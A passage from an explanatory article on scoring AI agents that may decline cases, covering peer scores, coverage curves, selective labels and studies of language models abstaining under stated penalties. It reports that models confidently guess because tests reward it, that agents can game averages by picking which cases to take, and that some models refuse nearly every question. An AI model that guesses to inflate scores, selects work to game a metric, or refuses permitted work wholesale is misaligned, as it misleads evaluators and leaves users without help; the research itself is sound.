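| Only the 200 hard changes | +20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A's advantage over the reviewer is largest on the hard changes, so A gets its best adjusted average by declining the routine ones, even though it is better than the reviewer on those too. The adjusted average therefore rewards picking work on which the reference is weak, just as the raw average rewarded picking easy work. The total doesn't reward either kind of selection. It falls from 60 to 20 when A keeps only the hard changes, because A gives up an expected gain of 0.05 with each routine change it declines.

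If scores are summed and a declined case scores 0, each decided case adds the agent's expected result minus the reference's to the expected total. An agent therefore gets the highest expected total by deciding exactly the cases on which it expects to beat the reference.

An agent can sometimes raise its total by declining cases. Say another software agent, C (not the C in the earlier example of linked scores), is right on 93% of routine changes and 50% of hard ones. If it decides everything, it gets 744 + 100 = 844 changes right, 14 more than the reviewer's 830. If it declines the hard changes, it gets 744 right against the reviewer's 720, so its total rises from 14 to 24. Declining also serves the buyer here, because C and the reviewer together get 854 changes right when the reviewer takes the hard ones.

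B and C both score 24, although B may be better at the changes they both decline. The Rasch model in the section on measuring difficulty gives B an estimated accuracy of 56.5% on the hard changes. If that estimate is right, B would gain about three points by deciding them, while C would lose ten.

Comparing agents by total score also requires a list of the cases assigned to each. An agent with 10,000 cases can easily outscore a better one with 1,000, so an evaluator should divide each total by the number of cases assigned, which doesn't change the agents' incentives. If agents choose freely from an open supply of cases, there is no such number, and a total partly measures how much work an agent does.

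To decide whether to take a hard change, the agent has to estimate the reviewer's chance of being right as well as its own. If it knows only its own, it will sometimes decline changes it should have taken, because it won't know that the reviewer was even less likely to get them right.

### How do forecasting platforms score unanswered questions?

Metaculus compares forecasters using a *peer score*. For each question, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, and multiplies by 100. In this invented example, three people forecast the same question.

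| Probability given to the actual outcome | Logarithm | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | +93 |
| 50% | −0.69 | +22 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −115 |

Peer scores on a question add up to zero. Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores, counting 0 for any question they didn't forecast. Metaculus gives less weight to questions whose answers are closely related. Forecasters also score 0 for the time before their first forecast on a question, so someone who is 20 points better than the others but joins halfway through gets only 10.

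Metaculus gives each entrant a share of the prize money proportional to the square of their total, and nothing if the total is negative. It squares the totals to encourage people to forecast every question and to start early. If A's totals were peer scores, deciding everything would give it a prize weight of 60² = 3,600, and deciding only the hard changes would give it 20² = 400. Even so, someone who expects to do worse than the others on a question is better off skipping it.

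Squaring also rewards taking risks. If an entrant averages *m* points per question with a standard deviation of *s*, and the results on *n* questions are independent, the expected square of the total is

*n*²*m*² + *ns*².

Entrants can increase the second term by making their results more variable. With *m* = 5 and *s* = 50, that term is ten times the first over 10 questions but only a tenth of it over 1,000. This fits Metaculus's description of the rule as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. In a short contest, an entrant with little skill could gain from extreme forecasts, particularly because a negative total is treated no worse than a total of zero.

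Before 2024, the tournament rule multiplied the exponential of a forecaster's summed score by their coverage, which for Metaculus includes how early they answered. Raising coverage from 80% to 100% increased the result by a quarter, enough to offset a fall of 0.22 in the summed score. Forecasters could therefore gain by answering a question on which they expected to do slightly worse than the crowd. The newer rule removes that reward for participation.

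Metaculus also has a leaderboard based on average peer scores, for people who research a few questions in depth. Metaculus explains in an essay on its design choices that it first ranked everyone by a plain average, and the winners had forecast fewer than five questions and been very lucky. The team then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. It finally chose to add imaginary questions with a score of 0 until everyone had at least 40. Someone with an average of +50 on five questions now gets 250/40, or about 6, and someone with an average of +20 on 30 questions gets 15.

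The added zeros deal with lucky beginners, but they don't stop experienced forecasters from being selective about which questions they answer. Once a forecaster has averaged +20 over 40 questions, answering another with an expected score of +10 would lower the average, even though it would mean beating the other forecasters again. Metaculus acknowledges that its average can discourage people from answering some questions.

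Adding up an agent's scores can still reward easy decisions if the baseline is too easy to beat. One Metaculus leaderboard totals scores that compare each forecast with chance, or 50% on a yes-or-no question. Almost anyone can beat chance on a nearly certain question, so this leaderboard rewards answering many easy ones.

The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting teams, instead gave members who skipped a question the median Brier score of the people in their group who had answered it. When scores are averaged over all the questions, this creates almost the same incentive as a total that counts skipped questions as zero, because skipping a question leaves the forecaster level with the group. A member gains by answering when they expect to beat the median, however hard the question is.

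The choice between the median and the mean can change whether someone should skip a question, though. Suppose five people's Brier scores on a question are 0.04, 0.09, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.81. The median is 0.09, but the one very bad forecast raises the mean to 0.24. Someone who expects to score 0.15 should skip the question if the rule fills in the median and answer it if the rule fills in the mean.

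ForecastBench counts a skipped question as a forecast of 50%, which is harsher. A forecaster who knows an event's probability and reports it honestly can expect to score at least as well as a 50% forecast, so they have no incentive to skip.

Any reference made up of other participants depends on who takes part. If weak forecasters skip the hard questions, the remaining forecasters are harder to beat, so an average forecaster who answers those questions gets a lower peer score than the same forecast would earn in a wider field. A developer comparing several AI agents can avoid this by using a fixed reference that answers every case.

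### How does error change with coverage?

An agent's error rate at one level of coverage is one point on a curve. To draw the whole curve, an evaluator sorts the cases from most to least confident, adds them in that order, and recalculates the share of wrong decisions as coverage grows.

Suppose A is more confident on every routine change than on any hard one. Its error rate is then 5% at 80% coverage, about 8% at 90% and 11% at full coverage. B's error rate at 80% coverage is 7%, two points higher than A's at the same coverage. B looks better only when its 7% at 80% coverage is compared with A's 11% at full coverage.

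*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) tests one image classifier at two confidence thresholds, 0.5 and 0.8. At the stricter threshold, the same classifier scored 0.06 better on the images it classified, but its coverage was 20 percentage points lower.

A change of threshold is unlikely to explain a rise in coverage combined with a fall in the error rate. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which of a language model's answers to release. Compared with a simpler confidence filter, it raised coverage on a set of trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The new component was evidently better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also beat the filter on a second set of questions, but scored worse there than declining every question would have.

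An agent that declines everything has a score of 0 and no error rate at all, which is one reason to report coverage alongside errors. For a given confidence threshold *t*, Terven and colleagues connect the measures with

average score = coverage × (1 − error rate − *t*).

The score is positive only if the share of right answers among those released is above the threshold.

Evaluators often reduce a curve to one number, such as the average error rate over all levels of coverage. This hides the levels at which each agent does well. The table compares two imaginary agents at two levels of coverage. The last two columns give the better of each agent's two possible scores per 100 cases.

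| | Error at 50% coverage | Error at 100% coverage | Average error | Score at *k* = 4 | Score at *k* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 1% | 12% | 6.5% | 47.5 | 40 |
| Agent G | 4% | 9% | 6.5% | 55 | 10 |

At *k* = 4, a buyer should choose G and let it decide every case. At *k* = 19, which means a threshold of 95%, F is much better if it decides only the half it is surest about. The average doesn't show this. A buyer who knows the penalty can compare the scores directly. A buyer who knows only how many cases human reviewers can handle can compare error rates at the corresponding coverage.

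### What if nobody learns the outcome?

Drawing a full curve requires the agent's decision on every case, including those it would normally decline, and a way to tell whether each decision was right. An agent that passes a case on may leave no record of what it would have decided. And sometimes nobody finds out what the right decision was, because the outcome depends on what the decision-maker did.

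*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines missing outcomes in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Software review has the same gap, because no one can observe whether a rejected change would have caused an incident.

D'Amour encountered the problem while helping a company evaluate automated loan decisions. The repayment record showed who was right when the system would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, but there was no record when the system would have approved a loan that the officer had refused.

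The more cases an AI system would approve that people refused, the less an evaluator can know about its error rate. Suppose loan officers approve 700 of 1,000 applications. The system would approve 650 of those 700, of which 26 ended in default, plus 100 that the officers refused. Its default rate could be anywhere from 3.5% (26/750), if all 100 would have repaid, to 16.8% (126/750), if none would have. The records can't narrow that range because they don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

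A statistical model could predict the missing outcomes from similar applicants whom the officers approved, but officers may have refused people for reasons that aren't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers for that situation. An exact estimate requires two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded facts, chance alone must determine which outcomes are known, and every kind of case must have some chance of a known outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the second condition as rarely reasonable, because the cases humans find easiest to refuse never have known outcomes.

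### Random assignment

Assigning cases at random can supply some of the missing information. For example, an evaluator could make B decide a random tenth of the 200 hard changes. If B got 11 of those 20 right, the best estimate would be 110 right out of 200, or 85.4% over all 1,000 changes. The estimate for the hard changes would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the evaluator would need a larger sample to distinguish B from C.

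Choe and colleagues develop this idea for agents whose chance of declining varies from case to case. They call the result the *counterfactual score*, the average score an agent would get if it weren't allowed to decline. For each case, the evaluator predicts the agent's score, *m*, from similar cases it decided. If the agent declined, the estimate is just *m*. If it decided the case with probability *a* and scored *s*, the estimate is

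*m* + (*s* − *m*)/*a*.

The second term corrects the prediction, and gets more weight when the agent rarely decides that kind of case. If the evaluator set the probabilities, the average over many cases is right even when the predictions are poor. If the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities, a bad model can make the average wrong. In one simulation, 95% confidence intervals from flexible models missed the true difference between two agents about 5% of the time, as they should, while intervals from simple linear models missed it every time.

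None of this works if an agent always declines a certain kind of case, because the decisions it would have made on those cases could be arbitrarily bad. Choe and colleagues suggest that evaluators require vendors to supply a version of the agent with at least a small, agreed chance of answering every case. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, call random declining impractical for systems that pass cases to humans. That objection is serious in a working hospital, where a forced decision could hurt a patient, but much less so in a test where nobody acts on the result.

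Researchers can also use random assignment to compare two ways of making decisions when the outcomes of refused cases stay unknown. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) propose giving human decision-makers AI advice on a random selection of cases. For example, loan officers might handle 1,000 applications with advice and 1,000 without it.

| | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid |
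|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| With advice | 720 | 30 | 690 |

Because the assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same number of applicants who would repay a loan. The officers with advice approved 25 more of these applicants, so they must have wrongly refused about 25 fewer. They also approved five fewer people who defaulted. The evaluator can work out both differences without knowing how many good applicants either group of officers refused.

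The method assumes that an applicant's repayment depends on whether they get the loan, not on how the officer decided. It also can't give an exact result for the AI system working alone, since the system may approve people whom the officers refused in both groups. D'Amour explains that combining the two groups still gives a narrower range for the system's result than comparing the system with either group separately.

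### A provisional decision on every case

An evaluator can avoid estimating an agent's missing decisions by recording a provisional decision before the agent passes a case on. Palomba and colleagues show that the effect of passing each case to a human is then simply

human's result − agent's provisional result,

where a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For agent C, the provisional decisions on the 200 hard changes would contain 100 right answers, against the reviewer's 110. Passing them on gains ten right decisions, which is the difference between C's totals of 24 and 14.

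Without provisional decisions, Palomba and colleagues can measure the effect of passing cases to humans only near the cutoff where the system starts doing so. They compare cases just on either side of the cutoff, assuming that both the system's and the humans' accuracy change smoothly there. If the system is right on 70% of the cases it barely keeps and humans are right on 78% of those it barely passes on, passing cases to humans adds about eight percentage points of accuracy at the cutoff. This comparison doesn't measure how accurate the system would be on the cases it passes to humans that are far from the cutoff.

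Choe and colleagues describe a score, due to Condessa and others, that gives credit for a declined case when the agent's provisional decision would have been wrong. They compare two classifiers on 100 cases each. Both are always right on 50 of the cases and decline 40 of the other 50. On those other 50, one classifier would be right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The better classifier gets 97% of the cases it decides right, and the worse one gets 93%. If they decided every case, they would get 90% and 80% right. Yet the worse classifier has the higher Condessa score, 0.72 against 0.66, because more of the decisions it withheld were wrong. The score tests whether an agent declines the right cases, and it would be a mistake to use it as a measure of skill.

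Evaluators should also ask for the provisional decision before the agent chooses whether to decline. Otherwise the agent may stop working on a case as soon as it decides to decline, and its hasty guess will be worse than the decision it could have made. If evaluators want to compare the provisional decision with that of the human who takes over, the human shouldn't see it, because it could influence theirs.

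Provisional decisions can't supply missing outcomes. If the agent would have approved a software change and the reviewer rejected it, the evaluator knows that they disagreed but not who was right. Running the rejected change in a test environment may settle some of these disagreements, and independent experts can examine others. Evaluators have no comparable test for a refused loan or a jailed defendant.

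## How do AI agents behave when the scoring rule changes?

A penalty for wrong decisions can change which agent ranks first even if no agent changes its behavior. Whether agents also start declining different cases depends on how the rule is used. An evaluator can state it in the prompt (the text given to the model), a developer can use it as the reward in training, or a buyer can pay agents according to it and let them choose their tasks. There is far more evidence about prompts and training than about the choice of tasks, and most of it comes from short questions with one right answer.

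### Tests that make guessing pay

Language models often state falsehoods confidently instead of saying that they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this habit persists partly because tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that declines when unsure, and a developer who chooses between them by score will keep the one that guesses.

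OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* covers the same argument and gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini wins on accuracy while making almost three times as many mistakes. A penalty of only 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead, by 20.7 points to 20.25 per 100 questions. Without a penalty, it could also have taken the lead by guessing, since three lucky guesses among the 52 questions it declined would have been enough.

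Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where an agent's change to a program either passes the tests or doesn't. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but even there saying "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

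The survey shows that these tests reward guessing, but not that they cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues also trace wrong answers to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Facts that follow no pattern are hard to learn from a single mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Better scoring would remove a reward for guessing, but the model would still not know those birthdays.

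Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points, a right answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. (The paper prints a penalty of two for this threshold, but its own formula gives three.) If the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, whereas a hidden penalty may simply favor the model whose habits happen to suit the evaluator. They want to add such rules to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because developers can ignore a separate test of false claims.

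*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how ordinary scoring can discourage a useful fix. The model answers the same question twice and declines to give a final answer if it judges the two inconsistent. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) gave fewer wrong answers with this fix but also fewer right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

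*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the same four models did decline questions more often as the threshold stated in the prompt rose. But at 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Other models barely changed their behaviour when the scoring rule changed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions), all of GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and 128 questions from GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt stated that a right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing and a mistake lost a set number of points, between 0.1 and 100. It also asked for a confidence level.

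At a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet the share of questions the models declined barely changed as the penalty rose, and on Humanity's Last Exam they still answered almost every question. The table shows four models' results on that exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Wang and colleagues divided the scores by one plus the penalty, so a model that got every question wrong would score close to −1 and one that declined them all would score 0.

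| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched it | Score from the model's own decisions | Score if stated confidence had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning version) | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, far below the 91% or more that these penalties require. At that confidence, it should have declined nearly everything, which would have avoided nearly all its losses.

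Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. The last column supports only part of that conclusion. Acting on their stated confidence would have improved all ten models' scores, but every score would still have been below zero, which is worse than never answering. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. The conclusion fits GPQA Diamond better, where the same model's confidence was only about 6 points off.

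The wording of the prompt may also partly explain why the models responded so little to the penalty. The rule was followed immediately by the instruction "provide your best answer", which a model could reasonably take to mean that it should answer whatever the penalty. In a second version, Wang and colleagues told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to decline if it was too low. This changed almost nothing, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

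### Declining more often or declining the right cases

A model that declines more often will usually make fewer mistakes, even if it picks the questions to decline at random. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model declines the right questions by first letting it answer or decline, then making it guess on the questions it declined. The results show what share of its wrong answers the model withheld and what share of its right answers it kept. A model that declined 40% of questions at random would withhold about 40% of its wrong answers and keep about 60% of its right ones, so the two shares would add up to about 100%. A total above 100% means the model is more likely to decline when its answer would be wrong.

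Zong and colleagues compared two prompts on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. One was an instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The other, called I-CALM, included a request for the model's confidence, five principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than declining when confidence is above 70%.

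| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" | 29.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" | 70.4% | 47.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 50.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 68.5% | 80.5% |

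Under the simple prompt, Llama withheld every wrong answer, but only by refusing nearly every question. This is an extreme case of a model declining more often without getting better at choosing which questions to decline. GPT-5 mini is a less obvious case. Only 22.0% of the answers it gave under the simple prompt were wrong, compared with 35.5% under I-CALM, but in doing so it withheld more than half of its right answers.

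I-CALM's advantage over simpler methods varies by model. Zong and colleagues report that it targets mistakes 28.7% better, on average, than ranking answers by the model's stated confidence and keeping the same number. That figure averages a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini. The results could also overstate how well the models choose when to decline, because Zong and colleagues ask for guesses only after a model has declined, and those guesses may be hasty.

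The experiment also shows which part of a rule matters. Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini extreme payoffs, apparently without the five principles. The fourth column below shows the confidence above which answering has the higher expected score.

| Right | Wrong | Declined | Should answer above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
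| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Multiplying the penalty for mistakes by 100 had almost no effect, which matches what Wang and colleagues found. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points had a large effect, but not a large enough one. No answer could earn more than one point, so GPT-5 mini should have declined every question, yet it still gave more than two thirds of the right answers it had. The model therefore responds to how a rule describes declining, but it doesn't seem to work out which choice scores higher.

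### Switching at the stated threshold

Moon's study directly tests whether models switch from answering to declining at the threshold they are given. It used 1,000 factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from different stages of training. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording. For 500 of the questions, Moon also tested adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions declined.

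| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised the share that the models declined by about 70 percentage points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered that share in both rows, although under the rule it should have risen. An evaluator who tested only one threshold with the extra line would see that the models declined 91% and might conclude that they were being careful.

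Other changes of wording also affected how often models declined to answer. At a threshold of 75%, models declined 35% of questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. They declined 55% when given no threshold, only a line permitting them to say "I don't know".

Moon also looked for inconsistent decisions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless the new threshold changed its estimate of how likely it is to be right. Without the extra line, the 12 versions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one broke it on 40%.

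With the extra line, most decisions were consistent, but only because the models declined nearly everything. The final version of OLMo 3, for example, declined 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold. When Moon made it answer those questions, it got 32% of them right, so declining them all was better than answering them all. But it also declined questions in that group that it had a good chance of getting right.

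These are small models, and the four frontier models in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues did decline more questions at higher thresholds. So did the large models in a study by Kumaran and others that Moon cites, although one of them, GPT-4o, declined 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. But size alone doesn't determine whether a model responds to the threshold. In eight further open models of up to 32 billion parameters, with the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share of questions they declined by between −0.6 and +4.8 percentage points.

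### Does the agent ignore the rule or misjudge its chances?

An agent that answers too often under a heavy penalty may estimate its chances of being right accurately but not use the estimate, or it may wrongly put those chances near 100%. These two faults need different fixes. In the software example, for instance, agent A's accuracy on the hard changes is 65%, below the 80% threshold that a penalty of 4 sets.

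Suppose A decides the hard changes anyway. If it gives itself a 65% chance of being right on them, it has the information it needs but isn't applying the rule. If it gives itself 90%, deciding them is consistent with the rule, but its estimate is wrong. A might instead pass on all the hard changes whatever the penalty. This would look excellent at a penalty of 4, but at a penalty of 1 it would give up 60 points (130 right decisions minus 70 wrong ones). The evaluator can tell these cases apart only by collecting A's probability on every change and testing at least two penalties.

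Moon told each model how likely its answer was to be right, so that it would not have to estimate this itself. On 50 questions, the model saw its own answer, a stated probability such as 70% and the scoring rule, then chose whether to give the answer or decline. At 70%, a model that followed the rule would give the answer when the threshold was 50% and decline when it was 90%. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for perfect compliance, the 12 small models averaged 0.037.

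That result suggests poor self-knowledge isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't quite conclusive, because some of the models gave about as much weight to their own judgment of the answer as to the probability in the prompt. When Moon left out the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.18. Moon notes that earlier work by Cheng-Kuang Wu and others also found that models chose better when they were given the decision on its own.

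Two larger models did better when Moon supplied the probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, though on only 20 questions. But when they had to decide about their own answers, with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share they declined by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. An agent may thus apply a threshold to a probability it is given but not to its own uncertainty.

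A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each small model judge whether its own answer was correct, converted that judgment into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability was above the threshold.

| Threshold | Coverage, extra line in the prompt | Coverage, outside threshold | Accuracy of released answers, outside threshold |
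|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 89% |

The models evidently didn't use all the information in their judgments when deciding whether to answer. On a scale where a right answer earns 1 and declining earns the threshold, the outside program scored 0.067 higher than the prompt at a 50% threshold. At 75%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 90%, both methods scored within 0.01 of what declining everything would earn.

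The conversion to a probability has to be worked out on cases similar to those it will be used on. When Moon worked it out on general trivia questions and applied it to the more obscure ones in PopQA, the program released 29% of answers at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than it would have by declining every question. The number of labeled cases also matters. For OLMo 3 at the same threshold, the program lost points with 100 labeled questions and gained points with 200. A company that adds an outside threshold to its agent should label a few hundred cases of the kind the agent will handle, and do so again when the work changes.

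### Training with the rule as the reward

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the failures above don't show that a model can't learn to follow a rule. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, using their score from the previous section as the reward (a wrong answer loses *t* points when the threshold is *t*).

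Four variants of the method were trained on 504 questions, with eight responses generated for each question on three occasions. The training prompts stated thresholds of 60%, 75% or 90%, and the final tests used 65% and 85%, which the model hadn't seen. In one variant, the prompts still varied the threshold but the reward always used 75%. If matching the reward to the stated threshold teaches a model to adjust to the threshold, the variants that do this should outperform the one with the fixed reward.

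Terven and colleagues found no consistent gain from matching the reward to the prompt, or from the other two changes they tested. They used a single machine and few questions, so this is weak evidence against training in general. Their separate component for releasing answers, which did better in the previous section, is a more elaborate version of Moon's outside threshold. They trained it on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong, and left the answering model unchanged.

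Reinforcement learning can also push a model into declining every question. In the method Terven and colleagues used, the learning signal for each response is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the model responds to a question eight times, answering wrongly once and declining seven times. The wrong answer gets a reward of −0.75 and the others average 0, so its signal is −0.75. Each declining response gets 0 and the others average about −0.11, so its signal is about +0.11. Training therefore makes the model decline that question more often.

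When all eight responses decline, every signal is zero. The model never answers, so it can't be rewarded for an answer it might have got right. A model that never declines has the reverse problem, because the reward can't strengthen a response that doesn't occur. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and others on models that collapse into always declining under this kind of training.

The more successful studies have mostly used one fixed rule. Terven and colleagues describe TruthRL, which gives different rewards for correct answers, declining and mistakes. It kept those rewards the same throughout its main experiments and reported gains. Moon summarizes two studies that put a changing rule in the prompt. Jiayun Wu and others (2025) found that a model's decisions remained insensitive to the threshold after training. Mohamadi and others (2025) found that one model trained with many penalties responded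 only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained with a single penalty, beat an outside threshold when the penalty was high. It seems easier to train a model to be cautious than to train it to adjust its caution on request. A buyer whose scoring rule stays the same may need only a cautious model.

Moon instead trained the decision by showing OLMo 3 examples of what to do, drawn from 2,276 trivia questions. The model was to answer a question if its estimated chance of being right was above the stated threshold and otherwise say "I don't know". One version was trained with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and another with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table shows how many questions each version answered after training.

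| Stated threshold | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a 30% threshold than at 50%, although a lower threshold should lead it to answer more. The version with four thresholds answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose, and it made inconsistent decisions on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the rule behind its training examples closely enough. It was also trained on 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

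Neither version lost knowledge in any obvious way. When told always to answer, the first was about as accurate as before. But how often they declined depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the first version's coverage at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%, and the second version reacted the same way. An evaluator who used only one prompt could therefore report almost any coverage for these models.

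The outcome also depends on the model. The same two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At a 75% threshold, which wasn't used in training, the model's average score rose from −0.054 to +0.088. Declining every question would score 0. Moon ran this training only once and tested it on 500 questions.

Training a model to state better probabilities can leave them useless for choosing which answers to trust, and ordinary calibration measures miss this failure. Moon trained three copies of OLMo 3 to report their estimated chance of being right. Two of them learned to report 29% for about 99% of their answers. The original model had reported near certainty almost every time, so the training greatly reduced its overconfidence and improved its average Brier score by 0.296. But a model that always gives 29% doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right, and at a threshold of 75%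 it declines everything. The same training on Qwen2.5-7B produced 14 different values and a useful score. Evaluators should check that the stated probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones after training.

### Choosing whole tasks

Agents that work in many steps also have an incentive to guess. A coding agent on SWE-bench gets nothing for reporting that a request is ambiguous, so submitting a doubtful change always scores at least as well as stopping to ask. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a model searches for the answer and doesn't find it.

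None of the experiments above let an agent choose among tasks, bid for them or hand one to someone else. Experiments that do this while varying the scoring rule seem to be scarce, so whether a stated penalty makes agents pick easier work is largely untested.

Results from question answering are a poor substitute for tests of agents. A model in Moon's experiments can assess a finished answer, whereas an agent choosing a task has to predict its success before it starts, which is harder. For OLMo 3, at thresholds from 50% to 75%, an outside threshold beat the trained model by 0.033 to 0.068 points per question when it was based on the finished answer, but by only 0.003 to 0.022 when it was based on the model's estimate before answering. However, unlike a model answering a trivia question from memory, an agent can run tests and look things up partway through a task, and may find out that it is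 failing in time to hand the work over.

Evaluators could run the missing experiment with ordinary tasks in a test environment. They would give copies of an agent the same tasks under different scoring rules, let each copy choose which to attempt, and then make it attempt the ones it had turned down. In the software example, agent C should leave the hard changes to the reviewer if it is scored on its total above the reviewer, but take them if it is scored on the number of right decisions. If C chose the same changes under both rules, the rule wouldn't explain its choice, even if that choice looked sensible under one of them.

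## Which scoring rules reward honest probabilities and careful work?

The experiments in the previous section show that agents often fail to act on a scoring rule. Developers who use a rule to train or choose agents also need to know what an agent that followed it perfectly would do. Some rules would lead that agent to misstate its probabilities, while others would keep it honest but give it little reason to look into a case before answering.

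### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. Its Brier score is (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't, so its expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The agent's report *r* affects only the first term, which is smallest when *r* = *p*. Lower scores are better, so the agent does best only by reporting honestly, which makes the Brier score proper.

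By contrast, if a rule's score is the probability given to the actual outcome, the expected score is a straight line in *r*, so the best report is always 0 or 1. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) explains that an agent should report 0 if its belief is below one half and 1 if it is above. This is why, in the earlier Brier Index example, someone with a belief of 70% could expect 0.58 from reporting it honestly and 0.70 from claiming certainty.

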